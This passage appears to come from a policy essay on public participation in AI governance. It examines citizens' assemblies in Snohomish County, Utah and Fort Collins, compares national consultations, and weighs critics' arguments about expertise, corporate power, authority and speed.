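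The assembly looked at AI systems that use search histories, health records, images of faces and government data. *Public Participation is Essential to Decide the Future of AI* (Zhang, 2024) reports that most participants wanted government agencies and courts, rather than developers, to decide who is accountable when a system causes harm. They also came to agree that a system which violates people's civil or human rights does serious harm even if it is "technically correct". This is a judgement about values, which fits Gilman's inference that technical experts cannot settle what counts as acceptable use. At the end, nearly all participants said they could explain what AI is and does, though this measures their confidence rather than their knowledge.

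Zhang reports no response from the government. No agency had commissioned the assembly, and in her account she was still urging agencies to try the method. A government was waiting for the next assembly's answer.

#### Snohomish County

Snohomish County, north of Seattle, held its assembly in the spring of 2026. Two local newsrooms had used public records to show that city staff in Washington State were using ChatGPT to write emails, speeches and even policy. County council members read the reports and sponsored a resolution supporting an assembly. The organiser, Civic Genius, sent letters to 15,000 random addresses and drew a representative group from those who replied, according to the National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly on AI*. The plan was for 40 members, but KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026) reports 29, each of whom received $500.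 KNKX was one of the two newsrooms, and its reporter answered the assembly's questions, so its account is firsthand but not fully independent.

Members spent three weekends hearing from experts, working in small groups and acting out scenes. In one scene, a caller having a heart attack tried to get help from an obtuse AI operator. This scene probably made people more cautious about AI than a briefing paper would have, especially since humans still answer the county's 911 calls.

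The county already used AI in several services, including licence-plate cameras and a tool that suggests questions to 911 operators. "Why are we here if they're already using this," one member asked on seeing the list. Pre-engagement, as Gilman and Jacob use the term, would have happened before the county bought these tools. Members could still set limits on the tools, but the county had chosen many of them without asking residents.

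The facilitators also controlled the scope. Jessica Rhodes, who works in an elementary school, complained that they kept steering people away from the environmental cost of data centres. She and a few others wrote recommendations on it in their own time, and the facilitators eventually agreed to add these as an appendix. Civic Genius said it had to keep the discussion on matters the county controls. The county executive kept staff away to protect the assembly's independence, so members wrote rules for officials without hearing from them. One council sponsor had wanted the IT department to attend.

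Thirty-five recommendations passed an anonymous vote that required 80% support. Members wanted staff to disclose when they use AI to answer residents' emails, and humans to make all final decisions. They also called for an oversight board of technical experts, residents and county employees that would classify systems by risk and plan audits. A proposal to use AI as a tool for employees, and not to replace whole departments, got 79%, which was one vote short if all 29 members voted. The final report also included proposals that had majority support but missed the 80% threshold, so the council could see where opinion was divided.

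Some members began to think differently about AI during the process. Hillary Moralez arrived hoping to stop the county's use of AI altogether and came to see its value for translation. Dhruv Raithatha, a software engineer who uses AI every day, said he had begun to think about its social effects. A reporter chose these two members to quote, so they may not represent the rest. An open public hearing would have been less likely to make them work together for three weekends.

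The council had agreed beforehand to receive and respond to the recommendations, according to Mehr Demokratie's *Civic Assembly develops AI guidelines for local government*. Members presented their report on 8 July, and council members said they would consider writing the proposals into law. The council recognized the assembly's work that month, as Richmond (2026) reported in *Snohomish County Council recognizes civic assembly's work on AI*. It does not appear to have adopted any of the proposals since. The assembly falls short of Gilman's 2012 standard because its proposals don't bind the council. It could still meet the looser test she gave Hillenbrand if the council explains which proposals it rejects and why.

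New America's Political Reform programme, where Gilman works, scheduled an online event about the assembly for November 2026. New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI* lists the two council sponsors and Sarah Jacob, Gilman's frequent co-author, among the speakers, but does not list Gilman.

#### Utah

In Utah, a coalition of nonprofits called Utah Common Ground began with open meetings and an online poll in the spring of 2026. The Daily Universe's *Utah Common Ground leads public forums on AI policy making* reports that 93% of respondents wanted stronger precautions for young people who use AI, and 90% wanted protections for workers whose jobs it threatens. Anyone could take part, so the percentages describe the respondents and not Utahns in general.

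In September, the coalition then held the Utah Solutions Forum, a two-day assembly of randomly selected delegates from three counties. Harkins (2026), in *He lost his ghost-writing job*, counts 38 delegates, though another report says 40. They included a ghostwriter who had lost work to AI and a writer who had used it to make sense of her health problems. At the start, 92% expected AI to make their lives both better and worse. Most felt they knew too little about it, so they first proposed a multilingual public information hub and state-funded classes.

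Their other proposals were tougher. They wanted independent studies of a data centre's environmental and economic effects before anyone builds it, and they wanted officials with a conflict of interest to stay out of decisions about AI. They also asked the state to add AI harms to its consumer complaints website. Only one delegate voted against the final set of ten proposals. That is impressive agreement for two days, but the choice of subject may have helped. An organiser told Leah Bowers of the Deseret News, in *Utahns speak their minds on AI policy* (2026), that they had picked AI partly because people had not yet split along party lines over it.

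Zach Boyd, who directs the state's Office of AI Policy, told the delegates he would look at their solutions "really carefully". The organisers planned to take the proposals to school boards, cities and counties, and possibly to the state, and to help delegates argue for them. This plan is closer to the ideas in *Civic Power* than anything in Snohomish, because some delegates may keep pressing officials after the assembly ends.

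### Ordinary consultation in three countries

Most governments consult the public on AI by publishing a document and inviting comments. Aaronson and Moreno (2025), in *Lost in Translation*, compared three such consultations. Australia asked about responsible AI, Colombia about a national plan for adopting AI, and the United States about AI models whose weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) others can download and use.

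Few people replied. Australia received 510 submissions, Colombia 73 and the United States 326, or about one for every million inhabitants. In Colombia, 42 of the 73 replies came from academics and only one from someone classed simply as an individual. Individuals sent 74% of the American comments, but Aaronson and Moreno think most were insiders who already followed the debate over open models. The American notice had nine main questions and 52 sub-questions, which must have put off almost everyone else.

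Australia made the most effort to consult the public. It allowed two months for comments, published background material, and held roundtables and an online town hall that drew 345 people. Colombia allowed just over a week and published its final plan six days after comments closed. The ministry told the researchers that its staff had analysed the comments carefully and used them, but the plan kept the structure of the draft and did not show what had changed.

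Aaronson and Moreno rated all three governments on a version of the participation scale in the GovAI Coalition's handbook. All three informed people, consulted them and acknowledged their comments, but none earned the rating "responsive". This seems a little harsh on Australia, whose officials linked the comments to specific measures, including an advisory group. However, the group was made up of experts and lasted only until September 2024.

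Random selection and payment clearly help with the first failure, since they bring in people who would never answer 52 sub-questions. They help less with the second, because a council can ignore 29 well-briefed residents almost as easily as a ministry can ignore 326 written comments, unless it has promised in advance to answer them. In 2025, Gilman and Jacob asked whether people who take part through digital tools hear what became of their views, and most of these exercises do not have a good answer yet.

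| Exercise | Participants | Selection | Authority | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alignment assembly with OpenAI, 2023 | 1,000 | Representative sample | OpenAI agreed to respond | A reply, with no specific product change |
| Collective Constitutional AI, 2023 | About 1,000 | Representative sample | Votes guided the constitution of one model | A trained model; effect on the 2026 constitution unknown |
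| Meta forum on generative AI | 1,545 | Representative sample | Advisory | Survey results for Meta |
| Forum on AI agents, 2025 | 503 | Representative samples in two countries | Advisory | No product change named |
| US Public Assembly on High Risk AI, 2023 | 40 | Random selection | None | No government response reported |
| Snohomish County, 2026 | 29 | Lottery | Council agreed to receive and respond | 35 recommendations; no adoption apparent |
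| Utah Solutions Forum, 2026 | 38 | Random selection | Advisory | Ten proposals for officials to consider |
| Consultations in Australia, Colombia and the US | 510, 73 and 326 submissions | Open to anyone | Advisory | None rated "responsive" |

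## Where critics disagree and what the evidence shows

Most critics of public participation in AI governance have argued with regulators, AI companies or other advocates of citizens' assemblies rather than with Gilman. Their objections are still relevant to her argument, and she has answered some of them, usually while writing about other subjects.

### Whether the public knows enough

In a 2023 television interview, Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, argued that AI companies should set the first limits on the technology themselves because nobody outside the industry could understand what was possible. He said government could add rules around the companies' work later. Schmidt was talking mainly about regulators, but he would presumably expect residents chosen by lottery to understand even less.

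Gilman's answer, as she told Hillenbrand, is that residents can deal with a complex issue if officials narrow it down and structure the discussion. Other advocates would have the public set values and priorities and leave experts to work out how to carry them out.

A 2025 citizens' assembly in Fort Collins, Colorado, shows that division in practice, though it dealt with the future of a former stadium site and not with AI. According to the City of Fort Collins' *Hughes Civic Assembly* (2025), 89% of members wanted the city to consult planners, architects and land-use experts about where to put each feature. Members also accepted advice from environmental groups that the land would not recover if the city left it alone. They could evidently absorb technical advice and knew which questions to refer to experts.

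Some evidence also comes from AI. The political theorist Hélène Landemore, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, points out that the model Anthropic trained on publicly chosen principles was less biased in some areas than the one trained on the company's own. Neblo, Esterling and Lazer (2026), in *From Participatory Experiments to Democratic Infrastructure*, draw on twenty years of running town halls between members of Congress and random samples of their constituents. Participants learned about difficult subjects such as immigration and health policy, and people who rarely vote were as willing to come as anyone else. The researchers conclude that the main obstacle is getting institutions to use the results, and that citizens' competence is a much smaller problem. They designed the format they are judging, but they have tested it for longer than anyone has tested assemblies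 on AI.

Schmidt is still partly right, because people won't think to forbid something if they don't know a system can do it, and what an assembly learns depends heavily on who chooses its experts.

Some AI decisions also suit an assembly much better than others. Residents are well placed to decide whether a county should use facial recognition, or how many wrongful refusals of benefits they would accept in exchange for faster payments. People disagree about these questions because they value different things, and there is usually time to discuss them. Finding out why a model has started giving dangerous answers suits an assembly poorly, because it takes specialist skill, speed and sometimes information that would be risky to share. Nobody can convene 40 residents while a system is failing, but an assembly could decide beforehand what officials may do in an emergency, and another could judge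 afterwards whether they kept to it.

Snohomish County could easily test Schmidt's claim. Engineers who had no part in the assembly could count how many of its 35 recommendations rest on a mistake about what AI can do, then do the same for rules written by officials and by an AI company. If the residents made no more mistakes than the professionals, Schmidt's claim would be much weaker.

### Organised conflict and company power

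The political scientist Henry Farrell makes a different complaint in *The AI democracy debate is weirdly narrow*, which summarises a paper he wrote with Hahrie Han. They think people who want to make AI democratic have mostly left out politics. Real democracies consist of groups struggling over power and resources, and the best hope is to keep that struggle peaceful and reasonably fair. An assembly chosen by lottery offers information about what the public might think. But the public has not authorised its members to decide anything, they don't report back to anyone, and they have probably disbanded by the time other people hear their recommendations.

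Farrell's example is OpenAI's 2023 call for teams to design democratic processes for AI. The company suggested questions such as how a chatbot should present disputed views. It did not ask who decides when to release a new model or who gets the money, and it said the experiments were not binding for now. Farrell doesn't blame hypocrisy, since many of the people involved sincerely believe in the idea. He suspects it appeals to engineers because they are used to building small, imperfect representations of large, complicated things. But the idea also lets a company get some democratic approval for awkward decisions without giving up control of the profitable ones.

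Later events mostly support him. Landemore, who advised the OpenAI programme and is far keener on assemblies than he is, writes that the programme fell far short of what the company's reach would allow. She also reports that a small team at Anthropic wrote the January 2026 constitution for Claude with input from the model and a few outside experts, but not from Claude's users. If that is right, the 2023 experiment gave the public no lasting role in writing Claude's rules.

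Cohen and Suzor (2024), in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, want the public to have ways of challenging what companies decide, in addition to deliberation. They argue that "the public interest" has no settled meaning, so any single consultation will leave somebody out. This is especially likely with general-purpose AI, because new uses keep affecting people whom nobody thought to invite. They set three conditions for what they call public contestability:

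- People can organise, which lets them pool money and expertise and turn scattered complaints into demands.
- No single body holds all the power over the system.
- The public can get information from sources the company does not control, such as independent audits.

*Civic Power* largely concedes the objection to lotteries, since it counts deliberative democracy as conventional reform. It does offer a defence of Gilman's wider programme, because its emphasis on organising is close to the first of Cohen and Suzor's conditions. But the means of influence it describes mostly apply to public agencies, and residents have no similar means of influencing an AI company unless legislators create them.

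Organised conflict can produce workable rules for an algorithm. In the United States, doctors, scientists, patients and donor families argued for about a decade over the formula that allocates donated kidneys, and reached a compromise that most of them could accept. The people with the most at stake took part, which would have been unlikely if participants had been chosen by lottery. But the process was slow, and kidney patients at least knew that the formula affected them, whereas someone rejected by a hiring algorithm may never learn that one was used.

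Farrell and Han would have to reconsider their view if an AI company delayed a release or gave up a profitable product because a randomly selected panel asked it to, without pressure from a regulator, lawsuit or boycott. No such case is known from the exercises with OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

### Authority and the Fort Collins vote

Public bodies can at least commit to acting on an assembly's advice, but Matthew Weil (2026), in *Consensus Without Consequence*, doubts that the advice changes much. Weil, who works at the Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, argues that Americans already have many ways to tell government what they want. The hard part, he says, is turning competing wishes into a policy that legislators will pass, fund and defend, which an assembly cannot do. People who give up their weekends and then see officials ignore them may trust government even less.

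Gilman, by contrast, told the Center on National Security (2021) that the fundamental problem was people feeling that their voices don't matter, which leads them to distrust institutions. The two diagnoses are compatible, since people may feel unheard because so little happens after they speak.

Weil was replying to Carolyn Lukensmeyer (2026, *Democracy in Practice*), who has organised large public deliberations since the 1990s. Lukensmeyer's best example is Fort Collins, where, she writes, voters directly ratified an assembly's recommendations for the first time in American history.

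In 2021, Fort Collins voters required the city to buy the 165-acre site of the demolished Hughes Stadium and keep it as public open land, but they did not settle what should go there. Conservationists wanted restored habitat, while cyclists wanted a bike park. The council set aside $150,000 for an assembly, according to KUNC's *Fort Collins moves closer to deciding Hughes Stadium site's future* (2025). Twenty residents, chosen by lottery to reflect the city's population, met for 30 hours over two weekends in April and May 2025. A recommendation needed 75% support to pass.

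The assembly backed a mixture of uses, and the council supported the plan by six votes to one at first reading. The City of Fort Collins' *Agenda Item Summary* (2025) shows that the council also added its own limits of 60 acres for natural area, 30 for environmental education and wildlife rescue, and 35 for a bike park. The assembly had mentioned a bike park as part of the mixture but did not pass it as a separate item, as nine of the 19 members who voted that day were neutral or unsure. The city's land conservation board advised the council against adopting the plan.

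A residents' group, Friends of Hughes Natural Area, then proposed a rival ballot measure to make the whole site a natural area. The council put its own plan on the same ballot. Larimer County (2025) published the official count.

| Proposal | Support in the assembly | Support in the city vote |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Multi-use plan (Question 2H) | 89% | 67.7% (37,218 for, 17,733 against) |
| Natural area only (Question 303) | 16% | 46.2% (25,148 for, 29,331 against) |
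| Bike park as a separate item | 47% | No separate question |

Gilman and Jacob write in New America's *The People's Plan for Hughes* (2025) that by upholding the recommendations, voters endorsed the process behind them. Lukensmeyer likewise calls the vote a referendum on deliberative democracy. Weil thinks it more likely that people just preferred one plan to the other. The ballot text mentioned a "civic assembly" without defining it, and CBS News reported the result as approval of a bike park.

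The vote count supports Weil. Voters answered two separate questions and could say yes to both. The 56,984 voters cast 62,366 yes votes in total, so at least 5,382 of them supported both the assembly's plan and the measure meant to replace it. Those people do not seem to have been choosing deliberation over interest-group politics.

Only three of the 19 assembly members wanted the whole site to be a natural area, compared with nearly half of voters. Hearing 30 hours of evidence may have changed members' minds, as deliberation is meant to do, or the assembly may have been less typical of the city than its demographics suggested. Neblo and colleagues warn that lotteries in general can have this second problem. A lottery can include poor single mothers, for example, but those who accept will tend to be the ones with a grandparent who can look after the children.

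The advocates also credit the assembly with work that others did. Gilman and Jacob say the assembly recommended roughly 60 acres of natural area, but its report sets no acreage, and 60 acres is the council's upper limit. Lukensmeyer says members proposed phases for carrying out the plan, but the report contains none. These errors are small, but they matter because Weil argues that officials do the hard part.

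The rival campaign is more awkward for Gilman. Lukensmeyer attributes it to "vested interests", but residents gathered signatures and forced a public vote, much as *Civic Power* might have advised. Weil thinks the lottery kept people with strong views from taking part, so they turned to the ballot. In Fort Collins, the organised residents and the randomly selected ones were on opposite sides, and Gilman and Jacob don't discuss what that means for her theory.

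The plan has led to action, though slowly. The City of Fort Collins' *Foothills Multi-Use Site* shows that by November 2026 the city had funded the planning, surveyed the site and begun working with Indigenous representatives. The city expects to finish a framework plan in 2027, with construction to come later. All of this went through the council, the voters and city staff, which is how Weil thinks assemblies should work. Gilman wants government and residents to share decisions, so she and Weil may not disagree much.

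Weil disagrees more sharply with Lukensmeyer's national proposal. She would let recommendations from an assembly that Congress had requested and endorsed skip committees and go to the floor of both houses. Weil objects that members use committees to find out which package can pass. One of Lukensmeyer's own examples supports his objection. In 2010, more than 3,400 Americans in 19 cities agreed on ways to reduce the national debt, and Congress did nothing meaningful about it.

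Other advocates would write assemblies into law. Neblo and colleagues want statutes that require legislators or regulators to respond on the record. They observe that politicians tend to hand over authority only when they want to avoid blame for a difficult decision, so voluntary assemblies will probably remain rare. Tyler Fisher's *City Charters are Deliberative Democracy's Friends* offers model charter clauses under which 50 residents would study one topic each year and the council would have to hold a hearing on their recommendations within 90 days.

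Fisher's minimum standards are very low. An assembly would have to meet for only three hours, a tenth of the time in Fort Collins. The minimum budget is $10,000, and paying 50 people the required $150 each would leave $2,500 for experts, facilitators and all other expenses. A reluctant council could comply by holding one rushed evening session and listening politely to the results. Such a law would require regular assemblies, but the council wouldn't have to adopt their recommendations.

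Fort Collins planned to survey residents after the election about what they knew and thought of the assembly. If done well, the survey could show whether voters had endorsed the process. To settle Weil's broader charge, researchers would need to follow similar assemblies for several years, comparing cities that are required to respond to them with cities that aren't, to see how many recommendations each group of cities funds and carries out.

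### Speed and scale

Forecasters who expect AI to advance very quickly may doubt that there is time for any of this. Landemore shares the worry but draws a different conclusion from it. In July 2026 more than 200 economists and AI researchers signed a statement urging economists, policymakers and technology leaders to act now. Landemore objects that society appears in it only as a beneficiary. With a few years to spare, she would hold in-person deliberations around the world, leading up to a global citizens' assembly. Because there may be less time than that, she proposes three tiers:

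1. Within months, AI companies would use their chatbots to ask people everywhere what AI should do, what it should never do and who should govern it. AI models would draft a short statement from the answers, showing where regions disagree.
2. People would then discuss the questions with one another online, helped by AI facilitators, and correct the draft.
3. Local and national assemblies, with referendums where possible, would feed into a global assembly that could approve, amend or replace the earlier text.

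The result would not be legally binding. Landemore compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce, though governments face some consequences for ignoring it. She admits that chatbot users don't represent humanity, and that AI models tend to flatten moral differences and sometimes reflect values more extreme than those of any society surveyed. It would also be hard to trace how millions of answers became one draft.

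A bigger difficulty is that if AI develops as fast as Landemore fears, the first tier may be the only one that ever happens. The companies would run that tier, and Farrell accuses them of keeping the important questions off the agenda. Landemore wants the United Nations to convene the final assembly to prevent the companies from controlling the process, but that assembly might never take place.

The first tier is clearly feasible. Landemore reports that Anthropic used an AI interviewer to question nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries in one week. The users did not hear one another's arguments, so this was closer to a very detailed survey than to deliberation.

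Bowling Green, Kentucky, got further on a local scale. According to Lukensmeyer, nearly 8,000 residents, about a tenth of the population, spent a month in 2025 proposing and voting on ideas for the area's growth. AI tools from Google's Jigsaw unit sorted the 2,000 ideas and identified common themes, including a wish not to become another Nashville. But the organisers had first sent clergy, teachers and business owners to talk to people in their living rooms, and that groundwork would be hard to repeat for the whole world in a few months.

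California's online consultation on wildfire recovery, also from 2025, had a more basic problem. People could comment in their own language, but the platform did not translate the comments, so Korean and Spanish speakers often could not read each other's. Current AI could easily translate them.

Weinberg's (2026) analysis for the Carnegie Endowment, *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, describes what AI tools could add to public deliberation. They can summarise thousands of long answers, explain technical documents in plain language during a discussion, and translate. They could also track what officials later did with each recommendation, which would help with the complaint that participants never hear back.

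The risks come largely from the same summaries. Weinberg imagines 10,000 comments on a transit plan, of which 200 describe its effect on one immigrant neighbourhood. A summary might fold those 200 into a general heading such as "community impact", and hardly anyone would notice. AI summaries also tend to make people sound more united than they are. Most public bodies lack the staff to check the summaries, and there is no recognised standard for the tools, so governments depend on the companies that sell them.

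Weinberg mainly proposes testing whether a tool preserves minority views as well as human summarisers do, and letting participants correct a summary before officials see it. Both seem sensible, but they take time, and saving time is much of the reason for using AI. Landemore's first tier would need these checks more than any city consultation, but would have the least time for them.

Gilman has not commented on Landemore's plan. She would presumably answer the problem of speed with pre-engagement, which gains time by consulting residents before a city has chosen a system. Fort Collins gives this some support, because the assembly's sessions spanned only about three weeks. Most of the time went on preparation and the city's follow-up. But residents' early advice can go out of date. Limits set for a chatbot may not make sense for an agent that books appointments and spends money, so a city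 would have to keep consulting residents.

Landemore's proposal could be tested in one country before being tried worldwide. The organisers would run the chatbot consultation and a citizens' assembly on the same questions, and the assembly would finish its own draft before seeing the AI-written one. If the two drafts were largely similar, the chatbot consultation would be a reasonable substitute when time is short. Large differences would show how much the public loses by skipping the assembly's slower discussion.
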